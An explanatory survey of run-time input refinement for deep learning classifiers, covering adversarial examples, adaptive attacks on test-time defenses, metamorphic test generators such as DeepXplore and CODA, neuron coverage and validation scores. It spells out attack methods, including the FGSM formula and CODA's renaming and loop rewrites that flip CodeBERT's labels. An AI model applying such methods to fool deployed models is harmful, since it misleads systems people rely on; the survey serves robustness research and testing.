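# Refining inputs at run time to make deep learning models more robust

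## What it means to refine an input at run time

Input refinement means changing an input to a deployed deep learning model at run time, without changing the model's weights, so that the model is more likely to answer correctly. For example, a program might rewrite a line of code, remove noise from a photograph or rephrase a prompt. This avoids retraining, the usual remedy for a model's mistakes, which takes labelled data, computing time and a new deployment. The basic difficulty is that the program must choose the change without access to the correct answer.

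### Classifiers and the inputs that defeat them

Most of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as an image or a piece of source code, and produces one score for each class on a fixed list. It predicts the class with the highest score. The weights are the numbers inside f that determine those scores. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors of f on the training set, a collection of examples with known labels. After deployment, the weights normally stay fixed, and f receives unlabelled inputs.

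Good training results are a reason to expect correct answers only on inputs similar to the training data. Statisticians describe such inputs with a probability distribution, called the training distribution, and deployed models regularly receive inputs from outside it. *Generalizing Neural Networks by Reflecting Deviating Data in Production* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car whose camera produces brighter or blurrier images than those in the training set. Such unintended drift is called natural shift. In the paper's demonstrations, one classifier mistook a brightened handwritten 7 for a 1, and another mistook a blurry dress for a pullover. Code models have a similar weakness, since renaming a variable can change the model's answer even though the program behaves the same. *A Framework for On the Fly Input Refinement for Deep Learning Models* (Rathnasuriya,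 2025) points out that such failures also happen well inside the training distribution, so shift does not explain every error.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the model err. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) defines "slightly" with a limit ε. An attack on an image x with true label y succeeds if it finds an alteration δ, no larger than ε, such that x + δ is still a valid image and the model f assigns it to a class other than y. In the version most researchers test, the limit applies separately to the change in each pixel value.

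For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A limit of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower any value by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A value of 3 can end up only between 0 and 11, because values cannot go below 0. A change this small is hard to see in a single pixel, but a CIFAR-10 image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and the attacker chooses a direction for each one.

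The simplest way to pick is the fast gradient sign method, which Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, write as

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x, y)).

Here ℓ is the loss, the measure of error that the model was trained to reduce. For each pixel value, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, then changes it by the full ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack, takes many smaller steps and recalculates the directions after each one.

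Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs a model answers correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still answers correctly under a stated attack with a stated limit. Wu, Yuan and Wu (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness via Runtime Masking and Cleansing*, measured both for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Its clean accuracy was 83.3%. With alterations limited to 8/255, its robust accuracy was 25.3% under the fast gradient sign method and 6.7% under PGD, so a robust accuracy means little without the name of the attack. Croce and colleagues explain that a weak attack misses alterations that would have worked, so the measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true one.

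Attackers also differ in what they know, and NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge as well as by goals and capabilities. A white-box attacker has the model's internals and can use them to compute gradients. A black-box attacker lacks the internals, but can build adversarial examples against a separately trained model and hope that they also work on the target. Guo and colleagues add a gray-box attacker, who has the model's weights but does not know about the defence. Gray-box results deserve some suspicion, since they show how well a defence undoes an attack aimed at an undefended model. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. In their tests, Croce and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the run-time procedure and has the parameters of every auxiliary model, but does not know the state of the random number generator.

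### The definition

Without refinement, the answer to an input x is f(x), where f is the base model. With refinement, it is f(r(x)), where r is the refiner, the program or model that changes the input. Guo and colleagues use the same construction with different letters. The one firm requirement is that refinement leaves f unchanged. The refiner can be a fixed routine, such as image compression, or a neural network. It can be random, and it can try several candidates on f before choosing one. When a method runs several refined copies through the base model and counts votes, each vote still has the form f(r(x)).

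The refiner may also return x untouched. Rathnasuriya, Zhao and Yang (2025), in *CodeImprove*, a system for code classifiers, write this option into their rule. They compute a validity score V(f, x), an estimate of whether the model can handle the input, and compare it with a threshold c:

- if V(f, x) ≤ c, the answer is f(T(x)), where T is a sequence of rewrites;
- if V(f, x) > c, the answer is f(x), as before.

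Estimating without the true label whether the base model will get an input wrong is input validation.

The refined input r(x) must have the same correct answer as the original input x. If y\*(x) is the correct answer to x in a given task, a change is meaning-preserving when y\*(r(x)) = y\*(x). Whether an edit meets this condition depends on the task. Turning a photograph grey is harmless if the task is to read a handwritten digit, but not if the task is to say which traffic light is on. Rathnasuriya suggests rephrasing "I'm over the moon about this product" as "I'm extremely happy with this product". This preserves the meaning for a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, but not for one that detects idioms, because the rephrasing removes the idiom.

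Nobody can check the equation at run time, because y\* is unknown. Code is easier to handle because a programmer can argue in advance that a rewriting rule preserves the behaviour of any program. Images and text seldom have such a rule, so designers keep the change small or use a second model to measure how similar the new input is to the original.

Preserving the input's meaning also doesn't guarantee a better answer. The base model failed on x because it reacts to features irrelevant to the task, and an edit that preserves meaning still changes those features in ways that may help or hurt. Researchers therefore measure both the correction success rate, which is the share of wrong answers that refinement makes right, and the mis-correction rate, which is the share of right answers that it makes wrong.

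### Neighbouring methods

Several other techniques aim at the same errors and differ in what they change.

| Approach | What changes | When | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | the weights, using newly labelled data | before redeployment | f′(x) |
| Adversarial training | the weights, using adversarial examples | before deployment | f′(x) |
| Test-time weight adaptation | the weights, in response to incoming inputs | at run time | fₓ(x) |
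| Output correction | the answer | after the model has run | c(f(x)) |
| Input refinement | the input | before or while the model processes it | f(r(x)) |

Adversarial training alters each training image, within the limit, to raise the loss as far as possible, and then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered image correctly. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, training on PGD examples raised the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy under PGD from 6.7% to 44.3% but lowered its clean accuracy from 83.3% to 78.7%. An engineer can combine adversarial training with refinement by putting a refiner in front of the adversarially trained network, which then serves as f.

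Croce and colleagues divide run-time methods into input purification, which alters the input before the model receives it, and model adaptation, which alters the model's parameters, internal state or intermediate activations. Runtime masking and cleansing, the method of Wu and colleagues, is a form of model adaptation. Before deployment, it builds a store of the training images and adversarial versions of them, with four times as many adversarial images as originals in the CIFAR-10 experiments. When a test image arrives, the method finds the 1,024 stored images nearest to it in the network's internal representation and trains the network on them for several steps. The network then classifies the unaltered test image. Afterward, the method trains the network again on ordinary images and keeps the updated weights for the next input. Because it changes the model f and not the input x, it is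 not input refinement, although it also acts at run time to make the model more robust.

The reported robust accuracy under PGD was 87.5%, compared with 6.7% for the bare network. But those attacks targeted the network as it stood after training. The original study also tried a stronger attack that used the network's weights from the previous round, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (2021) classifies even that one as non-adaptive. When *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) tried an attack that accounted for the adaptation, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.6% to 8.0%. With an adversarially trained network underneath, it fell from 71.7% to 39.6%, lower than adversarial training achieved alone. Results for a refiner are open to the same doubt if it was tested only against attackers who didn't know about it.

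Researchers are still working on weight adaptation for language models. *Microfitting* (2026) describes training adapters, small sets of additional weights, on generated questions and answers. In the first round, the score on held-out questions rose from 0.485 to 0.635. An adapter can leave the original weights unchanged, but it adds newly trained parameters to the function that produces the answer, so this is not f(r(x)) either.

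Output correction replaces the model's answer and leaves both x and f unchanged. It is sometimes hard to distinguish from refinement. Xiao and colleagues describe their tool, InputReflector, as replacing a deviating image with a similar one from the training set, which sounds like refinement, but their algorithm then returns the stored label of that training image without having f classify it. This makes InputReflector closer to a nearest-neighbour classifier that replaces f on difficult inputs.

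### Two origins

Software engineers were altering inputs to unreliable programs long before anyone deployed a deep network. Ammann and Knight (1986), in *Data Diversity*, proposed running one program on several logically equivalent forms of an input and choosing among the outputs by a vote or an acceptance test. They had avionics and life-support systems in mind, and had observed that many faults cause a failure only in special cases and that some programs can take the same input in many equivalent forms. The bibliography *Automatic Software Repair* (2018) lists this idea under input modification, alongside a later technique for handling files that crash or compromise an application.

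That technique comes from Long, Ganesh and colleagues, in *Automatic Input Rectification*. Their system, SOAP, learns limits from ordinary files, for instance that a PNG image is at most 1,920 pixels wide. It passes files within the limits unchanged and edits any others until they comply. For example, a PNG file with an enormous stated width and height made the web browser Dillo reserve too little memory and write past the end of it. SOAP prevents this by reducing the stated size to the learned limit. SOAP also altered 110 harmless files that happened to break a limit. Of these, 83 looked the same afterwards, but some of the others came out truncated, skewed or in different colours. *Input Repair via Synthesis and Lightweight Error Feedback* (2022) describes a method that relies only on feedback about whether an attempted input is incomplete or incorrect, without a description of the file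 format or an analysis of the program. It repaired 77% of invalid inputs within four minutes.

A second line of work in software engineering adapts programs to the tools that inspect them. Static analysers look for bugs in code without running it, and they raise many false alarms. van Tonder and Le Goues (2020), in *Tailoring Programs for Static Analysis via Program Transformation*, rewrite the code temporarily, run the unmodified analyser and restore the original. For example, the PHP analyser PHPStan failed to track a variable that received its value inside an if-condition. Moving the assignment one line up, in 27 places across two projects, removed 82 false alarms. Rathnasuriya and colleagues cite this work as a precedent for adapting code to deep learning models. A person who knows which pattern PHPStan mishandles can write a template for it, but the patterns that a neural network mishandles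 are not known in advance, so a search has to find a helpful rewrite for each input.

Security researchers arrived at the same approach by studying adversarial images. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, noticed that almost every image data set consists of JPG files and tried recompressing adversarial images before classifying them. This often recovered much of the lost accuracy when the alteration was small, but was not enough when it was larger. Guo and colleagues compared five transformations on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using a network that could reach 76% accuracy at best. Averaging the network's predictions over 30 random crops gave the right class for 40 to 60% of attacked images. Rebuilding the image from a random sample of its pixels, or from patches of clean photographs, gave the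 right class for 30 to 40%. Those are gray-box results with an unmodified network. Their black-box experiments used networks trained on transformed images, so they are weaker evidence about refinement alone because they combine it with retraining.

### A three-stage template

Rathnasuriya combines these ideas in a doctoral research plan with three stages: validation, transformation and search. Validation flags inputs that the base model will probably get wrong. The plan has separate designs for encoder models, which turn an input into an internal representation suited to classification, for decoder models, which generate output piece by piece, and for models that combine the two. Transformation supplies the permitted changes, which are equivalent rewrites and adjustments to the model's internal representation of the program for code, synonyms and rephrasing for text, and adjustments of brightness,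 contrast or angle for images. Because many changes are possible and their order can vary, the search stage looks through the combinations. An evolutionary search, for example, keeps a population of altered versions and recombines the better ones over several generations, and the best version then goes to the base model.

"Better" here means a higher validation score. The method uses the same score to choose which inputs to alter and to guide the search, and neither step uses the true label. If the score is unreliable, a thorough search can do harm, because it may find a version of the input on which the model is confident and wrong.

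Only part of the plan was finished when Rathnasuriya published it. That part, the system CodeImprove, consisted of validation for encoder models of code, 15 rewriting operators and the evolutionary search. CodeImprove raised accuracy by up to 8.78 percentage points on two classification tasks, vulnerability detection and defect prediction. Validation for the other two kinds of model and the transformations for text and images were scheduled for the first three months of 2025. The measurements therefore cover only code, although the paper's abstract refers to fewer mispredictions "across various domains".

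In a follow-up, *On-the-Fly Input Adaptation for Reliable Code Intelligence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) narrow the scope to code and examine latent changes, which the earlier plan had included without reporting results. A latent change shifts the model's internal representation of an input instead of its text. The weights stay fixed, but the shifted representation may not correspond to any program that could be written, so a latent change counts as refinement only in the wide sense that includes changes made while the model is processing the input. Rathnasuriya and Yang tested rewrites and latent changes on two classifiers for vulnerability detection. For models that generate code, they measured only how well existing uncertainty scores pick out wrong outputs, and found that most were not far above chance. Their methods for adapting generation were still proposals, and they planned to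 build and evaluate the full pipeline within 12 months.

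## Generating test inputs that expose a model's failures

A test generator makes the same kinds of edit as a refiner, for the opposite purpose. It starts from a seed, an input x that the base model f answers correctly, and searches for a meaning-preserving change that makes the model answer wrongly. In symbols, it looks for an altered input t(x) such that

f(x) = y\*(x), y\*(t(x)) = y\*(x) and f(t(x)) ≠ y\*(x).

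A refiner looks for an edit that corrects a wrong answer, whereas a test generator looks for one that makes a correct answer wrong. The test generator's success is easier to check. If f was right about the seed and the edit preserves the meaning, any new answer is a failure. When a refiner's edit changes the answer, the change may correct an error, replace one error with another, or make a correct answer wrong. A high success rate for test generators therefore shows that models are sensitive to edits that preserve the meaning, but not that a helpful edit is easy to recognise.

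### Metamorphic relations

Testers often lack correct answers too, which is called the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing avoids it by comparing two of a program's outputs with each other. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that computes sines. A tester may not know the sine of 1.2, but does know that it equals the sine of π − 1.2, so the program has a bug if it gives different outputs for the two. A rule like this, which states how the output should behave when the input changes in a particular way, is called a metamorphic relation. For classifiers, the usual relation is that the answer should stay the same.

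In *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, Tian, Chen and Jin (2023) used CodeBERT, a model pre-trained on program code and natural language, to classify C functions by what they do. It labelled a bubble sort as "sort" with 96.5% confidence. They then turned each `for` loop into an equivalent `while` loop and renamed the array from `a` to `t` and its length from `n` to `len`. The function still sorted arrays in the same way, but CodeBERT now labelled it "palindrome" with 90.9% confidence.

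For images, a common relation is that a change in lighting should not change the answer. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) slightly darkened a photograph of a road. A steering network correctly turned left on the original but turned right, towards the guardrail, on the darker version.

Relations, like meaning-preserving changes, depend on the task. Asgari and colleagues mention tests that change the whole numbers written in a program. This alters what the program computes, but a model that infers variable types should still give the same answer. A relation checks only consistency, so the test passes if the model gives the same wrong answer twice. If the two answers differ, at least one of them is wrong, but the test doesn't show which.

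### Searching with gradients and coverage

DeepXplore uses gradients to search for edits that cause errors, instead of trying random edits and checking the relation each time. It runs several networks trained for the same task and treats disagreement between them as a sign that at least one is wrong. It also tries to activate as many of each network's neurons as possible. Neurons are small units that each compute a number from the outputs of earlier units, and neuron coverage is the share of them whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. Pei and colleagues modelled it on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. Code coverage itself is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, since ten random inputs ran every line of code for all their networks but activated at most about a third of the neurons.

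The search runs as follows:

1. Take a seed that all the networks assign to the same class c, and pick one network j at random.
2. Pick a neuron n that no test has activated yet.
3. Compute how each input value affects the objective Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂fₙ(x).
4. Restrict the change to a permitted kind, such as making every pixel brighter by the same amount, and take a step that raises the objective.
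5. If network j now disagrees with the others, save the input as a test. Otherwise return to step 2.

Here Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and fₙ(x) is the output of neuron n. The objective keeps the other networks at class c, pushes network j away from it and activates the new neuron. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance these goals. Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks for images, driving and malware detection, with 2,000 seeds each, and found 789 to 2,000 inputs per network that caused disagreement.

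Turning on the coverage term made the search find fewer failures. In three runs on handwritten digits, the counts fell from 871 to 776, 789 to 680 and 734 to 658. Pei and colleagues accept this because the failures were more diverse, but they measured diversity as the average distance from the seed, which also rises when the alterations simply get larger.

*DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018), a successor to DeepXplore, needs only one network. It compares the network's answer on an altered image with its answer on the original. It alters the image to raise the scores of the closest competing classes, lower the score of the original class and activate selected neurons. When an altered image increases coverage and stays close to the original, DLFuzz keeps it as a seed for further alteration. On six image classifiers, it produced on average more than four times as many adversarial inputs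 as DeepXplore, with alterations about 90% smaller.

### Searching for edits to code

Source code can't be changed in small numerical steps, because there is nothing halfway between a `for` loop and a `while` loop. The possible variable names are also practically unlimited. CODA, the generator of Tian, Chen and Jin, narrows the choice of changes by using programs that the model puts in a different class. It first finds the class with the model's second-highest probability for the seed. From the training programs that the model correctly assigns to that class, it samples 256 and keeps the 64 most similar to the seed, ignoring variable names.

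CODA then makes the seed look more like these 64 programs without changing its behaviour. For example, if three quarters of their loops are `while` loops, it converts each `for` loop in the seed to a `while` loop with a probability of three quarters. It creates 64 versions this way and keeps the one closest to the reference programs. Finally, it replaces variable names with names from the reference programs, starting with those closest in meaning, and queries the model after each replacement until the answer changes. The model's answer for the sort function changed to "palindrome" because the function's new loops and names came from a palindrome checker.

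Tian and colleagues tested CODA on 15 models, made by fine-tuning three pre-trained models on five classification tasks. Depending on the pre-trained model, CODA turned an average of 71% to 74% of correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 34% to 43% for CARROT and 38% to 47% for ALERT, two earlier generators. The whole experiment took 197 hours with CODA, 291 with CARROT and 375 with ALERT. Renaming mattered more than restructuring. On CodeBERT, CODA's average rate fell from 73% to 35% without renaming, but only to 63% without restructuring.

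Refiners for code use many of the same rewrites, so these rates are relevant to the risk of mis-correction. For most correctly classified programs in these experiments, CODA found a rewrite that preserved the program's behaviour but made the model's answer wrong. The rates do not measure how often an arbitrary rewrite does harm, because CODA searches specifically for harmful ones.

Asgari and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of metamorphic testing for code models and found that all of them tested robustness rather than fairness or other qualities. They recommend more work on models that generate code, and shared benchmarks for comparing search methods. They also want researchers to measure how natural and readable the rewritten code is and how often it compiles. Tian and colleagues had four programmers rate the naturalness of edits on a five-point scale. Edits by CODA and ALERT averaged about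 4.5, while those by CARROT, which inserts code that never runs, averaged 2.9.

### Invalid tests and changed labels

A failure on a generated input counts against the model only if the input still makes sense and has its original label. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person can confidently assign it a label from the task's list. Validity in this sense depends only on the image, whereas input validation also depends on the base model. The researchers ran five generators and asked 220 people to label the generated images, two people per image. The data sets were MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and ImageNet.

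Each cell in the table gives the share of images that people judged valid, followed by the share of those valid images that kept the seed's label. Riccio and Tonella left out images if the two judges disagreed about their validity.

| Generator | How it alters images | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | changes pixels | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | changes pixels | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
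| Sinvad | uses a generative model | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | uses a generative model | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | redraws digit outlines | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not tested |

Most images were valid, but many no longer matched their original label. Sinvad produced convincing house numbers, yet only 9% of the valid ones still showed the original digit. In the other 91%, the model's supposed mistake may have been a correct reading of a new digit. The DLFuzz paper reported a manual check of all 366 of its adversarial inputs, which found none whose identity had changed. That agrees with the high rates for MNIST and ImageNet, the two data sets used in that paper, but the rate on SVHN was only 50%. The samples were small, with 100 images per generator for the digit tasks and 20 for ImageNet, all from a single class in each data set.

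A generative model that can turn a 5 into a convincing 1 while generating tests could make the same mistake when used to refine an image.

Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validity checkers. Both use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images. It rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately, so the checkers reject images with poor reconstructions. Their verdicts matched human judgments 78% of the time overall, but only 11% and 16% on DeepXplore's MNIST images. People could still read most of those digits, but the checkers rejected many because the background was no longer fully black. On ImageNet the checkers accepted everything, including Sinvad images that people saw as incoherent patches. A refiner that picks out unusual images for correction, as InputReflector does, could likewise flag valid images by mistake.

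### The dispute over neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues found some evidence that coverage reflects different behaviour. In a digit classifier that activated about 84 neurons per image, two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, while two images of different digits shared 46. But later experiments mostly suggest that higher coverage does not lead to more failures.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, added a term that rewards activating more neurons to two standard attacks and produced 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the attack's success in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. Its correlation with naturalness was strongly positive in 1 result and negative in 44. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations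 between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, restricted an attack so that it barely changed coverage, and found that it still succeeded almost every time.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that the failures credited to high coverage more likely come from the adversarial search that runs alongside it. Consistent with this, DeepXplore found more failures with the coverage term switched off. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) examined several newer coverage measures as well and concluded that they are not good indicators of fault detection.

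Yuan and colleagues (2023) tried to improve on earlier measures with Neural Coverage (NLC), which has no threshold and instead measures how widely neurons' outputs spread and vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that adding tests can lower the NLC score. Suppose two inputs give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, a variance of 100. Adding two inputs with outputs +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the original two. Yuan and colleagues had suggested counting only inputs that raise the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. In experiments, reordering the tests lowered the score by up to 10.4%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

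Kim and colleagues also object to judging coverage by the number of failures found. A set of adversarial examples can reveal many failures while leaving ordinary inputs untested, so a good test set might have high coverage and few failures. This is a reasonable argument for using coverage to measure breadth, but it doesn't support using coverage to guide a search for failures, as DeepXplore and DLFuzz did.

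### Retraining on the failures

Researchers usually add generated failures to the training data. Pei and colleagues added 100 generated digits, labelled by a majority vote of their networks, and reported that accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than when they added random or adversarial images. Guo, Jiang and colleagues added 114 and improved accuracy by up to 1.8%. Neither result shows whether the networks became harder to attack.

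Yan and colleagues compared retraining on coverage-guided tests with adversarial training on PGD examples, and evaluated each network on clean images, on coverage-guided tests and under a PGD attack. The table shows results for one network per data set. Brackets show the change from the original network in percentage points.

| Network | Retrained with | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on coverage-guided tests | Robust accuracy under PGD |
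|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | coverage-guided tests | 98.7% (−0.3) | 91.0% (+1.1) | 0% (0) |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | PGD examples | 97.0% (−2.0) | 90.1% (+0.2) | 30.5% (+30.3) |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | coverage-guided tests | 75.4% (−16.4) | 60.5% (+1.4) | 0.1% (+0.1) |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | PGD examples | 86.7% (−5.0) | 57.5% (−1.7) | 36.6% (+36.6) |
| SADL-1, SVHN | coverage-guided tests | 94.0% (+4.3) | 83.0% (+6.9) | 0% (0) |
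| SADL-1, SVHN | PGD examples | 85.8% (−3.9) | 71.3% (−4.8) | 46.6% (+46.6) |

Each kind of retraining helped mainly against the kind of alteration it used. Retraining on coverage-guided tests brought small gains on similar tests and almost none against PGD. PGD training brought large gains against PGD, but it lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 5 points in these three networks and made two of them worse on coverage-guided tests. The effect of coverage-guided retraining on clean accuracy ranged from a gain of 4.3 points on SVHN to a loss of 16.4 points on CIFAR-10. A second CIFAR-10 network, VGG-16, fell to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Yan and colleagues attribute this drop to very large alterations in the generated images, which kept the training from converging.

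Retraining looked better for code models. Tian and colleagues generated examples from half of each test set, fine-tuned the models on them and tested them on examples from the other half. Fine-tuning with CODA's examples corrected 74% of the failures that CODA had found in the second half, 66% of those ALERT had found and 62% of those CARROT had found. Clean accuracy stayed within one point of the original. But those failures came from searches against the original models, so the 74% does not measure how well the fine-tuned models would withstand a new search.

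## Deciding which inputs need refinement

Refining an input that the base model already answers correctly cannot improve the answer and may make it wrong. Ideally, a refiner would change only the inputs that the model gets wrong, but at run time nobody knows which those are.

A validator, the program that carries out input validation, therefore relies on signs that tend to accompany errors, such as low confidence or unstable answers. It misses errors that don't show these signs.

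### Errors and unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection recognises inputs unlike the training data. It overlaps with input validation, but a model can misjudge familiar inputs and still handle unfamiliar ones correctly. In the CodeImprove experiments, Rathnasuriya and colleagues trained CodeBERT to detect vulnerabilities in C functions from two open-source projects. It misjudged 37% of the test functions, although they came from the same projects as the training functions. Conversely, faint background noise can make a detector reject an image of a digit that people read easily. Riccio and Tonella suggest training detectors on slightly noisy images as well, and adding human judgments of what the images mean.

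A refiner can lower a model's accuracy if it targets unfamiliar inputs instead of inputs the model is likely to get wrong. InputReflector looks for inputs that deviate from the training data. When Rathnasuriya and colleagues adapted it to code, it lowered the accuracy of all three models they tried on defect prediction, by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points. They attribute the drop to its focus on unfamiliar inputs, since many errors occur on familiar ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to InputReflector because it normally also trains on images distorted beyond recognition, and they found no equivalent for code.

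### Measuring a validation score

Researchers usually compare validation scores by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers score 0.6 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

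A perfect score has an AUC of 1, and random numbers have an AUC of about 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means that the ranking is partly backwards, and reversing it turns an AUC of 0.4 into 0.6. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all of them does not change it. For the same reason, an engineer cannot work out where to put the threshold from the AUC alone, even when it is high.

### The model's own confidence

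A classifier normally converts its class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest validation score is the confidence, the largest of these probabilities. If a model gives "vulnerable" a probability of 0.9 and "safe" a probability of 0.1, its confidence is 0.9. The margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities, which is 0.8 in this example. Entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely, so a high value indicates an uncertain prediction.

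These scores take almost no computation, but they come from the same output that may be wrong. If a model has learned to associate a variable name with the wrong class, that name can make the model more confident in a wrong prediction.

Rathnasuriya and colleagues tested ten standard scores on three code classifiers (CodeBERT, RoBERTa and GraphCodeBERT) and two tasks, vulnerability detection, which has two classes, and defect prediction, which has four (no defect, wrong output, timeout and runtime error). The highest AUC was 0.624. The six scores that need only one ordinary run of the model had AUCs from 0.391 to 0.595, and reversing the scores with AUCs below 0.5 would bring none above 0.61.

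Some of the published AUCs cannot be right. With two classes, confidence, margin and entropy all depend on one probability, so they rank the inputs in the same order or in reverse. Their AUCs should therefore be equal or add up to 1, but the published values for CodeBERT on vulnerability detection are 0.552 for confidence, 0.473 for margin and 0.414 for entropy. The general finding that these scores are weak may well hold, though the differences between them mean little.

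*UncertaintyZoo* (2025), a toolkit with 29 such methods, reports figures that do fit the arithmetic. For CodeBERT on vulnerability detection, confidence and margin have the same absolute correlation with correctness, 0.106. Scores can also transfer poorly between models. The score with the strongest correlation on CodeBERT, 0.953, reached only 0.295 on ChatGLM3, a chat model.

Larger classifiers have the same problem. In their 2026 study of input adaptation, Rathnasuriya and Yang tested four standard scores on DeepSeek-Coder-7B and CodeLlama-7B, each with about seven billion weights. On vulnerability detection, their AUCs ranged from 0.559 to 0.621.

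Raw class scores contain information that is lost when they are converted to probabilities. Raw scores of 8 and 6 give the same probabilities as 3 and 1, because the conversion keeps only the differences. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *When to Answer and When to Defer*, trained a small model to predict from the raw scores whether a defect prediction was correct. For DeepSeek-Coder-7B, this lowered the mean squared error of the predicted chance of being correct from 0.130 to 0.098. When the system answered only the 80% of inputs with the highest predicted chance of a correct answer, over 90% of its answers were right. Without the accuracy on all inputs for comparison, that figure does not show how much the small model helped.

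### Disagreement under dropout or across an ensemble

Another approach is to disturb the model and see whether its answer changes. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step, and Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this at run time. The validator runs the same input through the network many times, with different neurons switched off each time, and averages the results. A deep ensemble instead runs the input through several networks trained separately from different random starting weights.

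Repeated runs can separate two kinds of uncertainty that produce the same average prediction. If one run gives "vulnerable" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the runs disagree and their average is 0.5. The average is also 0.5 when both runs give 0.5, although they agree. Mutual information measures this disagreement by subtracting the average entropy of the runs from the entropy of their average. It is about 0.53 bits in the first case and zero in the second.

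On the code classifiers, Monte Carlo dropout was the best of the ten standard scores, but its AUC was only 0.607 to 0.624. Ensembles reached 0.507 to 0.571, although they require training and storing several networks. Rathnasuriya and colleagues suggest that the runs are too alike. If the same misleading variable name affects every run, they will all give the same wrong answer.

### Small classifiers on intermediate layers

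A deep network processes an input in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. *DISSECTOR* (Wang, 2020) introduced a validator for image models that checks how much the intermediate layers support the final answer. The validator reached an average AUC of 0.8935 and added only 3.3 to 5.8 milliseconds of running time.

CodeImprove applies the idea to code:

1. Before deployment, copy the base model up to an intermediate layer k and freeze the copied weights.
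2. Apply dropout to the output of that layer, and train one new layer that maps it to the classes of the task. The result is sub-model k.
3. Do the same for other layers. Training took about 15 minutes for vulnerability detection and 20 for defect prediction.
4. At run time, let the base model choose an answer a, and let each sub-model compute its own probability pₖ(a) for that answer.
5. Turn each sub-model's probabilities into a validity score vₖ, and take a weighted average over the layers.

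The base model stays unchanged. The trained layers are essential to the method. Applying the same formulas to the hidden states (the layers' outputs) without training gave AUCs of only 0.451 to 0.607.

The published formula for step 5 is

vₖ = pₖ(a) + Bₖ if a is the top class of sub-model k, and vₖ = pₖ(a) − Bₖ otherwise.

The paper defines Bₖ as a gap between two probabilities. If a "is correct", Bₖ is pₖ(a) minus the second-highest probability. If a "is incorrect", Bₖ is the highest probability minus pₖ(a).

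Read literally, this requires the true label. For example, a sub-model might assign a probability of 0.8 to class a in a two-class problem. If a is the true label, Bₖ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the score is 1.4. If a is wrong, the highest probability is pₖ(a) itself, so Bₖ is 0 and the score is 0.8. Nobody could compute such a score at run time, and its AUC would be inflated because the score already uses the true label.

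The formula works without the label if "correct" means that the sub-model agrees with the base model. With two classes, both cases then reduce to vₖ = 3pₖ(a) − 1. A probability of 0.8 gives a score of 1.4, and a probability of 0.2 gives −0.4.

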